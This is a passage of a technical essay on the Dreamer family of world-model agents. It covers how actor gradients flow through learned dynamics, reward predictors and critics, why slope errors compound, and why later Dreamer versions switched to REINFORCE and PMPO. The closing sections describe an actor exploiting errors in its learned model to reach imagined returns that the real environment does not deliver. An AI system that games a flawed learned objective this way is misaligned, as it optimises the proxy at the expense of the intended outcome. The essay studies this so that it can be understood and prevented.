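| a₀ → s₁ → critic value v₁ | −0.9 |
| a₀ → s₁ → s₂ → critic value v₂ | −0.405 |
| a₀ → s₁ → a₁ → s₂ → critic value v₂ | +0.2025 |
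| Total | −1.5525 |

The total is negative, so a stronger first push toward zero would raise the return. The route through the later action has the opposite sign because the second push partly compensates for errors in the first. If the first push is too weak, s₁ is larger, and the actor makes the second push stronger.

To get the gradient for θ, the agent multiplies each action's slope by that action's direct dependence on θ and adds up the results. Backpropagation does all this in one backward pass, without following each route separately. Each imagined state affects the next both directly and through the action, so the number of routes doubles with each further step. With 15 steps, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, routes from the first action to the last state.

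The gradient that Hafner and colleagues define includes the routes through later actions, but not every implementation includes them. The *dreamer model* code in RLlib, an open-source library of reinforcement learning agents, applies a stop-gradient to each state before passing it to the actor. This removes the fourth route and changes the slope in the example to −1.755. The omission matters less as the actor improves, because when the later actions are already the best ones according to the model, small changes to them barely affect the return.

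### Frozen weights and open paths

The world model's weights stay fixed while the actor trains. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.dreamer*, a later implementation, also excludes the critic's weights from the actor's update and treats the starting states as constants. Without these measures, gradient descent could lower the actor's loss by making the critic predict higher values or by changing how the encoder represents the starting images.

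Derivatives can still pass through a network whose weights are frozen. For example, if y = wx and w is frozen at 3, y still rises by 3 for every unit that x rises. Similarly, the output of a frozen dynamics network still depends on the state and action it receives, and the agent can calculate how strongly. If the program also applied a stop-gradient to every imagined state, all the slopes in the table would be zero, and an actor with continuous actions would learn nothing from this loss.

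Real rewards affect the actor only through these frozen networks. Even r₀ in the lambda-return is a prediction, although the starting state comes from a recorded step with a real reward. If the predicted reward rises in a direction where the real reward falls, the actor's gradient follows the prediction.

### What the critic adds

Fifteen imagined steps cover 30 of the 1,000 simulator steps in an episode. With a discount of 0.99, rewards about 100 decisions ahead still matter, and a pendulum or a hopping robot may need many steps of preparation before it receives any reward. The critic lets the actor learn this preparation because it can assign a high value to a state from which reward is still far away.

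To test this, Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with two agents that had no critic, using a range of imagination horizons. One trained an actor by backpropagation through the model to maximize only the predicted rewards within the horizon. The other was PlaNet, which plans at decision time. All three agents used latent states trained by image reconstruction. Dreamer's final performance depended much less on the horizon than the others' did, and it performed well even with short horizons. With a horizon of 20 steps, it beat both alternatives on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

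The two agents without a critic could both make a two-legged walker move, which mostly requires reacting to the present situation, but they were too shortsighted for tasks such as hopping or swinging up an acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. One of them trained its actor with derivatives of the model, so derivatives alone do not explain Dreamer's advantage over PlaNet. Much of that advantage probably comes from the critic. These scores do not show whether PlaNet also exploited model errors more than Dreamer did.

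### Results on 20 control tasks

Hafner and colleagues ran the complete agent with the same settings on all 20 control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. They compared it with PlaNet and with D4PG, a strong model-free agent that trains its actor through a learned critic. The table shows the average scores and the scores on five of the tasks.

| Task | PlaNet, 5 million steps | D4PG, 100 million steps | Dreamer, 5 million steps |
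|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 945 | 968 | 962 |
| Finger, spinning an object | 495 | 986 | 499 |
| Cheetah, running | 496 | 524 | 895 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, sparse reward | 1 | 482 | 812 |
| Acrobot swing-up | 3 | 92 | 365 |
| Average | 332 | 786 | 823 |

Dreamer averaged 823, far above PlaNet's 332, and beat D4PG's 786 with a twentieth of the data. Hafner (2020) reports in *Introducing Dreamer* that Dreamer needed 28 hours of simulated experience and D4PG needed 23 days. Dreamer also trained faster than PlaNet, taking about 3 hours per million steps on one graphics processor, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

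The comparison with PlaNet is the more controlled one, because both agents learn the same kind of world model from the same amount of experience. However, Hafner and colleagues made every action in PlaNet last two simulator steps, whereas the original PlaNet used a duration chosen for each task. This change may explain some of PlaNet's low scores.

Dreamer's lead over D4PG is less clear than the averages suggest. D4PG has no scores for the two tasks with a four-legged robot, where Dreamer did well. On the 18 tasks with scores for both agents, Dreamer averaged 814, but D4PG scored higher on 12. Dreamer leads on average because it did much better on several tasks where D4PG did poorly, such as the cart-pole with sparse rewards. The results are strong evidence that Dreamer learns from less data, but only weak evidence that it learns better behavior in the end.

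Dreamer also learned successful behavior in some Atari games, using straight-through gradients and a horizon of 10 steps. Hafner and colleagues acknowledged, however, that agents trained purely in a world model were not yet competitive on Atari. Later Dreamer agents changed the actor's update. The second agent, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), added REINFORCE to the actor's loss but still used only backpropagation for continuous control.

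## When good predictions give bad gradients

An actor trained by backpropagation through the model needs both the imagined return and its gradient to be accurate. If the return is wrong, for instance because the reward predictor overrates some states, every optimizer that relies on the model does worse, including those that use only the return's value. But the return can also be almost exactly right while its gradient is wrong. The actor then takes bad steps on a good objective, while optimizers that don't differentiate the model are unaffected.

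### A ripple in the model

Suppose that an action a really moves the state to s′ = s + a, and that the model predicts

s′ = s + a + 0.01 sin(a/0.001)

The prediction is never off by more than 0.01. The true slope with respect to a is 1, but the model's slope is 1 + 10 cos(a/0.001), which ranges from −9 to 11 and has the wrong sign for about 47% of actions.

World models learn from prediction errors, and this ripple adds only 0.00005 to the mean squared error. If the recorded states contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, removing the ripple would lower the loss by half a percent. Training on longer predictions doesn't solve the problem. Amos and colleagues trained their dynamics network to predict several steps in a row, but their loss still compared predicted states with recorded ones. A recording has no slopes to compare with the model's, because it shows only what followed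 the action taken, not what would have followed a slightly different one.

*Open-DiffLoco* (Opat, 2026) proves that, in general, a bound on prediction error alone cannot limit the slope error. Its example is an error of the form (1/n) sin(n²s), which shrinks toward zero as n grows while its slope grows without limit. If the error's curvature is also limited, the slope error is at most proportional to the square root of the product of the prediction error and a measure of the curvature. In the ripple above, the prediction error is 0.01 and the curvature reaches 10,000, so this square root is 10, which matches the slope error found before.

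A trained network is unlikely to contain such a fine ripple, and less curvature makes the slopes much more reliable. But the bound on the slope error shrinks only with the square root of the prediction error, so halving it at a fixed curvature takes a prediction error four times smaller. Models can also rank differently on the two errors. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) compares ways to initialize a dynamics network and measures both errors. On a cart-pole task, Sobolev pretraining gave a lower one-step prediction error than TDec-Init, but TDec-Init gave the lower Jacobian error at every sample size.

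Random actions turn the ripple's bias into variance. If the actor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its actions spread over many periods of the ripple, and the average slope is almost exactly 1 again. But the slope still varies from action to action with a standard deviation of about 7, so the agent would need about 5,000 samples to estimate the average to within 0.1.

### Fifteen slopes multiplied together

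Over a rollout, the chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive steps. If each step multiplies a small difference in the state by 1.3, the difference is about 51 times larger after 15 steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.7, about 0.5% of it remains. Researchers call these two cases exploding and vanishing gradients. When gradients vanish, the actor learns almost nothing about how its first action affects the last reward.

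*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) relates the growth of a product of Jacobian matrices to their eigenvalues, the factors by which each matrix scales certain directions. If the largest eigenvalue is usually above 1, the product tends to grow exponentially. The gradient through a single rollout can also explode in one direction and vanish in another.

A large gradient may be correct, since the real system may be just as sensitive. Even then, it is correct only for tiny changes. In the example with a factor of 1.3, shifting the first state by 0.01 shifts the last one by 0.5, and the reward may have a quite different slope there.

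Errors in the slopes compound too. If the model's factor is 5% too high at every step, the product is about twice its true value after 15 steps. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, derives the general rule. Let xₜ be the sensitivity of the state to the actor's parameters, and let eₜ be the model's error in that sensitivity. Then

eₜ₊₁ = Âₜeₜ + ΔAₜxₜ + ΔBₜΠₜ + B̂ₜΔΠₜ

Here Âₜ is the model's slope from one state to the next, including the effect of the state on the actor's action, and B̂ₜ is the model's slope with respect to the action. ΔAₜ and ΔBₜ are the errors in these slopes. Πₜ is the slope of the action with respect to the actor's parameters, and ΔΠₜ is the error in Πₜ caused by the difference between the imagined and real states. The first term multiplies the error from all earlier steps by Âₜ, while the other three add new errors at each step. If later steps magnify these errors, a slope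 error therefore does the most harm early in a rollout.

Timor and colleagues' bound on the gap between imagined and realized return does not limit gradient error here, because it applies to returns and not to their slopes. It also assumes that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, where L_f and L_π are the largest factors by which the dynamics and the policy can magnify a difference in their inputs. With γ = 0.99, L_f(1 + L_π) must be below about 1.01, so the bound does not cover a system that magnifies differences by 1.3 per step.

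### Smooth returns with random gradients

The clearest case of a good objective with useless gradients comes from a learned model. *PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) used the same Gaussian process model as PILCO, but sampled trajectories from it and backpropagated through them, whereas PILCO computed the distribution of future states analytically. Earlier attempts at this sampling approach had failed, and the usual explanation was that the actor got stuck in local optima.

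Parmas and colleagues moved the policy's parameters along one random direction and computed the return and its gradient from 1,000 sampled trajectories at each point. At one end of the line the gradient was accurate. At the other end its variance was about 400,000 times larger, so an accurate estimate would have required some 400 million trajectories. Yet the expected return appeared to be smooth along the whole line. They checked this by measuring how the return changed over larger steps, and separately with an estimator that uses returns without differentiating them, and the two results agreed.

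The return computed from the samples therefore contained a ripple too small to see on a plot but steep enough to dominate the gradient, like the sine in the earlier example. The ripple came from a long chain of nonlinear steps in which tiny differences grow, a property that Parmas and colleagues compare to chaos. They stress that the gradient's direction becomes essentially random as well as its length, so scaling down long gradients shortens the steps without correcting their direction.

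On the full swing-up task, with 30 steps per episode and moderate noise, backpropagation succeeded in 74% of 100 runs, while the estimator based on returns succeeded in 96% with the same kind of model. On a unicycle-balancing task with 20 steps, a linear policy and little noise, backpropagation did better, succeeding in 80% of runs compared with 47% for the other estimator.

Metz and colleagues found the same growth in variance without any model error. They trained a four-legged robot called Ant by differentiating through Brax, a physics simulator. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, even though the return was smooth when averaged over the policy's randomness. The variance also depended on the policy. The gradients exploded with the usual initial weights, but when they multiplied those weights by 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradients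 remained stable. An actor can therefore move into or out of a region of unstable gradients as it learns.

Training Ant with gradients through 400 steps failed completely, despite an extensive search over settings. Metz and colleagues also tried many combinations of learning rate and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, but none worked.

The direction of a gradient can also become unreliable without the gradient exploding. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of 24 masses and springs twice, once in double precision and once in single precision, which rounds numbers more coarsely. They then compared the gradients of the final error with respect to the stiffness of the springs. After 80 steps, the two errors differed by at most about 2 parts in 10,000, but the cosine of the angle between their gradients had dropped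 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. After 320 steps, the cosine was 0.48, and it was 0.25 when they repeated the run on other hardware.

Rounding the simulated states caused this, since computing only the derivatives in single precision left the cosine above 0.999. The chain's sensitivity varied by at most a factor of 15 over 300 steps, so a check for exploding gradients would have found nothing unusual. Shu and colleagues used one simulator with two levels of rounding, but a learned model usually differs from the real system by far more than a rounding error.

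### Contact and other jumps

Contact between objects can also make gradients wrong, because a small change in an action can change the outcome abruptly. A ball that clears a wall by a millimeter lands somewhere quite different from one that hits it. Suppose the ball clears the wall and earns a reward of 1 if the action is at least 0, and otherwise earns 0. An actor with a mean action of 0 and a noise level of 0.1 succeeds half the time. Raising the mean by 0.01 raises its success rate by about 4 percentage points, so the slope of the expected reward is about 4. But the reward is flat on both sides of the jump, so every sampled slope is 0. The variance of the sampled slopes is therefore also 0, and doesn't reveal the error. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a similar example to show that averaging slopes can give the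 wrong answer however many samples one takes.

Standard neural networks are continuous, so they cannot contain a true jump, but they can contain a steep ramp. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, about one action in 250 falls on it and has a slope of 1,000. The average slope is again 4, which is correct, but a batch of 50 samples has an 82% chance of missing the ramp and giving a gradient of 0. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It makes accuracy conflict with usable gradients, because as a model learns to predict a collision more precisely, its ramp gets steeper and fewer samples land on it. Discrete actions and latent states also create jumps, and the straight-through gradient used to get past them is biased.

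Suh and colleagues compared backpropagation with the estimator based on returns on simulated tasks, using exact derivatives. In one task, a block pushes another toward a goal over 200 steps, and a spring models the contact between them. Backpropagation did better when the spring was soft, but the estimator based on returns did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a tennis task of the same length, the policy moves a paddle to bounce balls to a target. The policy trained by backpropagation missed many of the balls, while the one trained with the estimator based on returns hit them from a range of starting positions.

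Repeated collisions can also magnify small differences. Shu and colleagues launched their chain of masses at a wall many times, varying the launch by about one part in a million. The chain bounced once, and the spread of the gradients stayed about the same. When there was a second wall behind the chain, it kept bouncing, and the spread grew about 70-fold from 40 to 1,300 steps.

It is less certain how much of the practical trouble comes from the discontinuities themselves. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) finds that on robot control tasks, carefully controlling variance often matters more than detecting discontinuities.

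### Gradients through learned dynamics

Most of these experiments used hand-written simulators. A learned network may behave better, because it tends to smooth over abrupt changes, or worse, because its gradients contain errors. Chen took measurements with a learned world model instead. An actor controlling a simulated humanoid robot learned to imitate 40 recorded motions by backpropagation through 32 imagined steps of the model, followed by a critic.

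The model's imagined return was close to the simulator's, differing by about 0.6% at one checkpoint. To test the model's gradients, Chen nudged the actions in the simulator and compared the change in return with the model's derivative. The correlation was between 0.95 and 0.98 over one step, between 0.80 and 0.89 over eight steps, and low over 32 steps. The model therefore predicted the return nearly correctly at a horizon where its gradient was inaccurate. These tests covered one robot and few states, and nudging the actions may be an imperfect way to measure the gradient over 32 steps. Still, compounding gradient errors would produce this pattern.

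The actor still learned well. Chen also trained the same network to copy a finished policy's actions, which gives it a correct target at every state. Copying took 1,478 to 1,499 updates to reach the required score, while backpropagation through the model took 1,549 at the same stage of development. A more accurate imagined gradient could therefore have saved few updates. Shortening the horizon did not speed up training either.

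An inaccurate gradient can be good enough if it still points roughly uphill. Shu and colleagues tested this by fitting the stiffness of springs with an exact gradient and an approximate one. In one setting the angle between the two was typically about 60 degrees, yet they led to similar results when the target came from the same simplified solver used for fitting, which made a perfect fit possible. When the target came from a more accurate solver, the exact gradient reduced the error to 0.4% of its initial value, but the approximate one reduced it only to 89%. The second case is closer to using a world model, which rarely matches its environment exactly.

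Some learned models support much longer chains than Chen's. *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022) uses gradients through a learned fluid simulator to shape objects that guide a flow. The designs kept improving as the rollouts grew to about 225 steps. One suggested reason is that noise added during the simulator's training may have made its gradients smoother. However, the task was to find a good design, not to train an actor that reacts to each new state.

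### The critic's own slope

The simplest way to avoid a long product is to cut it. Metz and colleagues did this with Ant by stopping the gradient at regular intervals within the 400 steps. The robot learned to walk with a narrow range of intervals. With shorter intervals, it typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet, because the gradient no longer connected its actions to later rewards.

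A critic can restore that connection. In the example with a factor of 1.3 per step, switching to the critic after five steps reduces the largest product from 51 to 3.7. The critic also estimates an average over many possible futures, and the experiment by Parmas and colleagues suggests this average can be smooth even when individual trajectories are not. The slope of the critic's estimate can then be more useful than an exact derivative of one long trajectory.

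But the critic's slope now replaces the gradient through everything after the cut, and the backward pass carries it to every earlier action. Opat points out that a critic with accurate values can therefore still bias the actor. If the critic contained the ripple 0.01 sin(s/0.001), its slope error of up to 10 would grow to as much as 37 when carried back to the start of the five steps, before discounting. Like the world model's loss, the critic's loss does not measure slope error, because it compares only values. In Dreamer's lambda-return, the critic appears at every imagined state after the first, so its slope enters the gradient at 15 states, not just the last.

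Choosing a horizon therefore means trading off model slopes against critic slopes, as Clavera and colleagues described. The results of Amos and colleagues fit this account, but they do not show how much of the decline at ten steps came from bad slopes rather than bad predictions.

Chen measured the critic's slope directly and found that its correlation with the true change in return was at most 0.11. Yet removing the critic increased the number of training iterations by 50%. Although the slope is unreliable at any one state, averaging over thousands of imagined trajectories may preserve small but consistent information about distant rewards, but the experiment does not establish this.

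Opat tried to train the critic's slope as well as its value. The method, JAVE, differentiates the Bellman equation to get a target for the slope and adds the difference between the critic's slope and that target to the critic's loss. On a simulated four-legged robot, it made the actor's gradients more stable, sped up early training, and allowed rollouts of 32 steps, but the improvement in final performance was not decisive.

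JAVE needs the slopes of the dynamics to compute its target, and it takes them from a learned one-step model. Opat acknowledges that this moves the problem from the critic to that model. The model could learn correct slopes from a differentiable simulator, but an agent that has only recordings of the real environment has no such source.

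## Why Dreamer replaced backpropagation with REINFORCE

Training the actor with REINFORCE can avoid bad slopes in the learned world model and critic, because REINFORCE uses the returns of imagined trajectories without differentiating them. The Dreamer agents switched to this estimator first for video games and later for robot control.

| Agent | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
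| Dreamer (2019) | Backpropagation with straight-through gradients | Backpropagation |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | REINFORCE | Backpropagation |
| DreamerV3, first text (January 2023) | REINFORCE | Backpropagation |
| DreamerV3, revised text and 2025 journal paper | REINFORCE | REINFORCE |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | PMPO, a relative of REINFORCE | None |

### A gradient from returns alone

Suppose that the actor picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and that the imagined return is then R(a). The expected return is the sum of π(a|s)R(a) over all actions. Only π depends on the actor's parameters here, and ∇π equals π∇ln π, so

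∇ Σₐ π(a|s)R(a) = Σₐ π(a|s)R(a)∇ln π(a|s)

The right-hand side is an average over the actor's own choices, so the agent can estimate it by sampling actions and multiplying each return by ∇ln π, the change in parameters that makes the sampled action more likely. This uses only the return's value, so it doesn't require derivatives of the model.

The agent can also subtract a baseline V(s) from every return. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and so Σₐ V(s)∇π(a|s) = V(s)∇1 = 0. The return minus the baseline is called the advantage, and Dreamer uses the critic's value of the state as the baseline.

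The earlier example, where an actor tries to keep a number close to zero, shows what the baseline does. The state is 1, the mean action is −0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The baseline is the actor's average return, −0.26. The table gives the gradient estimates from two equally likely actions.

| Action | Return | REINFORCE, no baseline | REINFORCE with baseline | Backpropagation |
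|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.34 | −3.4 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| −0.6 | −0.18 | +1.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

All three methods give the same estimate on average, but their individual estimates vary by different amounts. Over the full range of noise, the standard deviation is about 3.0 for REINFORCE without a baseline, 1.2 with one, and 0.2 for backpropagation. REINFORCE with a baseline therefore needs about 35 times as many samples as backpropagation for the same accuracy. If the model contains the ripple from the previous section, the standard deviation for backpropagation rises to about 6.5, while REINFORCE with a baseline stays at 1.2 because the ripple barely changes any return.

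An agent with a world model can generate many samples. DreamerV2 generated 2,500 imagined trajectories in parallel, and over a full training run on an Atari game it learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

### Two estimators in one loss

The actor loss in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* contains both estimators:

actor loss = −Σₜ [ρ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) sg(Gₜ − vₜ) + (1 − ρ)Gₜ + κ entropy(sₜ)]

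Here Gₜ is the lambda-return, vₜ is the critic's value, and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term is REINFORCE, and its stop-gradient, sg, means that it changes only the probability of the sampled action. The second term has no stop-gradient and is backpropagation through the model, as in the first Dreamer. The third term, weighted by κ, rewards the actor for keeping its choices random. Randomness is especially important with REINFORCE, which learns about an action only by sampling it.

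Hafner and colleagues found that REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari and backpropagation substantially better on continuous control. Their actor loss weights REINFORCE by ρ and backpropagation by 1 − ρ. They set ρ to 1 for Atari and 0 for continuous control, so each final agent uses only one of the two estimators.

One likely reason for the difference is that DreamerV2 represents the world with discrete variables. Its latent state has 32 variables with 32 classes each, in place of the first Dreamer's 30 Gaussian variables. Atari actions are also discrete. Backpropagation therefore needs straight-through gradients for both the latents and the actions, and these gradients can point in the wrong direction even if every prediction is correct.

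Suppose a game has two buttons, A and B. B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing. Let x be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let the model predict a reward of 3x² − 2x. This prediction is right for both buttons. But the training data only contains x = 0 and x = 1, so it doesn't constrain the model's slope, which is −2 at A and 4 at B. If the actor presses B 20% of the time, the average straight-through gradient is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8, so the actor learns to press B less. The true gradient is 1, which REINFORCE gives on average.

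### The Atari ablation

Hafner and colleagues tested each estimator alone on 55 Atari games. They compared its scores with those of a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 that used both, and counted scores within 5% of each other as ties.

| Estimator | Better than the mixture | Worse | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through gradients alone | 5 games | 44 | 6 |
| REINFORCE alone | 18 games | 24 | 13 |

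Training the actor with straight-through gradients alone, without REINFORCE, lowered the agent's median score across games from 1.64 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional player. Hafner and colleagues conjecture that straight-through gradients are too biased to train the actor on their own.

The case for dropping straight-through gradients altogether is weaker. The mixture did better than REINFORCE alone on more games than it did worse, and much better on James Bond and Seaquest. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the low variance of straight-through gradients helps early learning, while unbiased REINFORCE gradients help the actor converge to a better solution. They tried changing the weights of the two gradients and the entropy bonus during training, which raised the final agent's median from 2.15 to 2.64 but lowered its mean from 11.33 to 10.45. They judged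 the overall benefit marginal and kept the simpler agent.

The experiment changed the actor's gradient but not the kind of latent state or action, so it leaves open whether the harm came from discrete latents, discrete actions or something else about Atari. The results on continuous control help narrow this down. There, an actor trained by backpropagation learned to make a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions stand up and walk from camera images, which Hafner and colleagues believed to be a first. The many action dimensions may help explain why backpropagation did better. REINFORCE uses one advantage for all 21 numbers, so it takes many samples to determine which of them helped, while backpropagation computes a separate slope for each.

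### One entropy bonus for all tasks

The next agent, DreamerV3, had to learn more than 150 tasks without being tuned separately for each. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) identified the entropy bonus as an obstacle, because the same bonus may be negligible in a task where returns range up to 500 and dominate in one where they range up to 1. DreamerV2 had used a bonus ten times larger for Atari than for most control tasks.

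To solve this, they divided the returns by a measure of their spread:

S = 95th percentile of the returns − 5th percentile, smoothed over updates

The actor then maximizes the expected value of Gₜ/max(1, S), plus an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.0003. Using percentiles keeps a few lucky episodes from setting the scale. The minimum of 1 matters when rewards are rare. If nearly all returns lie within 0.02 of each other, the differences may be prediction noise, and dividing by 0.02 would magnify them 50-fold. The minimum prevents this because it allows returns to be scaled down but never up, and Hafner and colleagues found it critical.

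Dreamer also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the probabilities of discrete actions. In Minecraft, where the agent has 25 actions, each one therefore has a probability of at least 0.0004. This prevents ln π from becoming extremely negative and gives the agent some chance of sampling every action.

This first text kept DreamerV2's split, with backpropagation for continuous actions and REINFORCE for discrete ones. Its printed loss puts a stop-gradient around the return in both cases. The stop-gradient must be an error for continuous actions, since it would leave backpropagation nothing to differentiate.

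DuaneNielsen (2023), a programmer who was rebuilding the agent, pointed out in *Normalizing advantages or returns* that the code used normalized advantages where the paper showed normalized returns. The advantages seemed to be about 20 times smaller, which would give the entropy bonus far more influence. Hafner replied with the derivation given above, in which subtracting the baseline makes individual terms smaller but leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the balance between return and entropy stays the same. He added that the paper could explain this much better.

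### REINFORCE for continuous actions

The revised text of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* gives the loss with the advantage written out, and uses it for both discrete and continuous actions:

actor loss = −Σₜ [sg((Gₜ − vₜ)/max(1, S)) ln π(aₜ|sₜ) + κ entropy(sₜ)]

The stop-gradient now covers all outputs of the world model and critic. These outputs determine how strongly to encourage each sampled action, but the actor's update doesn't use their derivatives. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) uses the same loss. It appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, so the switch for continuous actions happened between January 2023 and then.

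Not every implementation followed. PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* still differentiates through the model if the actor's actions are continuous, and uses REINFORCE otherwise.

After the switch, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized agents on 20 control tasks with camera images and matched the best agents when given direct measurements of the robot's state. REINFORCE can therefore work well on continuous control, even though it did substantially worse than backpropagation in DreamerV2. But the optimizer, the networks and the critic's training had also changed since then, so these scores don't show that REINFORCE had become the better estimator.

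### Dreamer 4 and the sign of the advantage

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, changed the actor loss again. Dreamer 4 uses PMPO, which keeps the sign of each advantage and discards its size. The agent sorts the imagined states of a batch into a positive set, where the advantage is at least 0, and a negative set. It then minimizes

actor loss = 0.5 × (average of ln π(a|s) over the negative set) − 0.5 × (average of ln π(a|s) over the positive set) + 0.3 × (average distance from a behavioral prior)

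The first two terms make actions with negative advantages less likely and those with positive advantages more likely. The third keeps the actor close to a policy that imitates recorded human play.

An advantage of 0.01 counts as much as an advantage of 100. A state's weight depends instead on how many states share its sign, because the positive and negative sets each get half of the total weight. If 90 states have positive advantages and 10 have negative ones, each negative state has nine times the weight of a positive one.

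Hafner and colleagues give two reasons for using PMPO. It removes the need to normalize returns, and it gives equal weight to tasks whose returns differ in scale. Equal weighting is useful because Dreamer 4 learns 20 Minecraft tasks with one network. However, the update no longer follows the exact gradient of the imagined return, because it ignores how much better or worse an action was.

### Possible reasons for the final switch

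Hafner and his coauthors explain why they chose REINFORCE for Atari and PMPO for Dreamer 4, but not why they gave up backpropagation for continuous actions, so that reason has to be inferred. In the actor sections of both the revised text and the *Nature* paper, they say only that the agent uses REINFORCE for all actions. Neither paper's list of the changes introduced in DreamerV3 includes the new estimator. They measured the importance of individual techniques by removing them from the agent on 14 tasks, but did not compare the two estimators.

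Bias from discrete latents is an obvious candidate because of the Atari results, and it could have made the gradients worse for continuous actions too. But discrete latents had not stopped backpropagation from outperforming REINFORCE on control tasks in 2020, and the first version of DreamerV3 had them and still used backpropagation for continuous actions. A continuous action directly enters the memory part of the latent state, which the reward predictor and critic take as input. Some of the gradient therefore reaches the action without passing through a discrete sample, which is impossible when the action itself is a discrete sample.

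Unstable gradients are another possible reason for the switch. DreamerV3 imagines about 15 steps, long enough for gradients to compound, and testing on over 150 tasks makes it more likely that some will cause trouble. But DreamerV2 also imagined 15 steps, which is again evidence against this explanation. Hafner and colleagues suggested that discrete latents might reduce exploding and vanishing gradients, because the straight-through estimator leaves out a factor that would otherwise scale the gradient.

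Switching to REINFORCE fits the aim of using one configuration everywhere, because the agent then needs only one actor loss for all action types. But the shared estimator was a simplification that this aim didn't require, since return normalization had already made a single entropy weight possible in the first version, when the agent still used two estimators.

REINFORCE also needs less memory and computation. Backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every imagined step and then run backward through the whole world model, whereas REINFORCE runs backward only through the actor. This saving matters little for the tasks affected by the switch. According to the revised text of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the agent used its smallest model, with 12 million parameters, for the control benchmarks, and a model with 200 million did no better.

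Backpropagation would require much more computation and memory for Dreamer 4, whose dynamics network has 1.6 billion parameters and runs four times for each imagined frame. Backpropagating through fifteen frames would mean differentiating through 60 passes. Hafner and colleagues do show concern about computing resources. They start only one imagined trajectory from each recorded context, partly to save memory, and they keep the large network frozen because training it as well brought only small benefits. But they do not mention backpropagation's computing demands as a reason for using PMPO. Dreamer 4 also divides mouse movements into 121 classes, so all its actions are discrete and backpropagation would have required straight-through gradients anyway.

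The wish for a single configuration has the most support of these explanations, because using one configuration across tasks was the stated goal of DreamerV3 as a whole. Lower compute requirements and more stable gradients may have made the choice easier. A direct test would be to train DreamerV3 on the same control tasks with each estimator, changing nothing else.

### The same objective by another route

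REINFORCE protects the actor from errors that affect slopes much more than returns, like the ripple or the half-pressed button, but not from errors in the returns themselves. In the earlier one-step example of model exploitation, REINFORCE would reach the same harmful θ as backpropagation because it maximizes the same imagined return.

REINFORCE is also vulnerable to large errors in the model's slope. If a model has learned that pushing left moves an object right, every imagined push to the left gets the wrong return. REINFORCE compares those returns, so it favors the wrong actions even though it doesn't differentiate through the model. It is immune only to slope errors that average out over the range of actions the actor tries.

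With REINFORCE, the critic's slope, which Chen found to be unreliable, no longer matters, but errors in the critic's values still do. When the critic is used as a baseline, even large errors make individual gradient estimates noisier without changing their average. But the critic also supplies the values inside the lambda-return, so if it overrates a state that the actor can reach, the actions leading there get advantages that are too high.

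The estimators may also differ in how quickly they lead the actor to an overrated state. Backpropagation can follow a slope toward such a state before the actor has reached it in imagination, while REINFORCE first has to sample actions that lead there. But REINFORCE can also lead the actor into an overrated region with a sharp edge, where backpropagation gets no signal because the slope on either side is zero. PMPO limits the effect of any single overestimate on the actor, since a huge advantage counts no more than a small one, but the actor can still move a long way toward the overrated state over many updates.

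### Where backpropagation survives

Much recent work on world models concerns other parts of the agent. In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort recent methods into four groups, by whether they improve the model's representations, focus it on relevant details, limit its errors, or tie it more closely to decisions. None of the groups is about how the actor gets its gradient, though one method in the survey, AWM, comes from an analysis of gradient paths. The analysis supports using predictions conditioned on actions rather than predictions that feed each imagined state into the next. This presumably helps because the gradient is then a product of fewer derivatives.

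Most recent agents that still train actors through learned dynamics control simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. Chen's 2026 humanoid agent is the closest of these to the first Dreamer because it takes both states and derivatives from a learned model. It learned almost as fast as a network that copied a finished policy. DMO, which Amigo and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes only the derivatives from a learned model, and it needed far fewer simulated steps than PPO.

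## How the actor exploits errors in dynamics, reward predictor and critic

Whichever gradient estimator is used, an error in the imagined return can mislead the actor when it makes the worse of two policies look like the better one. An error that overrates all policies by the same amount does not mislead the actor, because the best policy in the model is still the best one in reality.

### When the model ranks two policies in the wrong order

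*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. Let J(π) be the realized return of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be its return under the learned dynamics. The model is exploitable if the available policies include two, A and B, for which

Ĵ(A) > Ĵ(B) but J(A) < J(B)

In the earlier one-step example, where the model's predicted next state is off by 0.6, the actor with θ = −0.36 has a higher imagined return than the actor with θ = −0.5 but a lower realized return.

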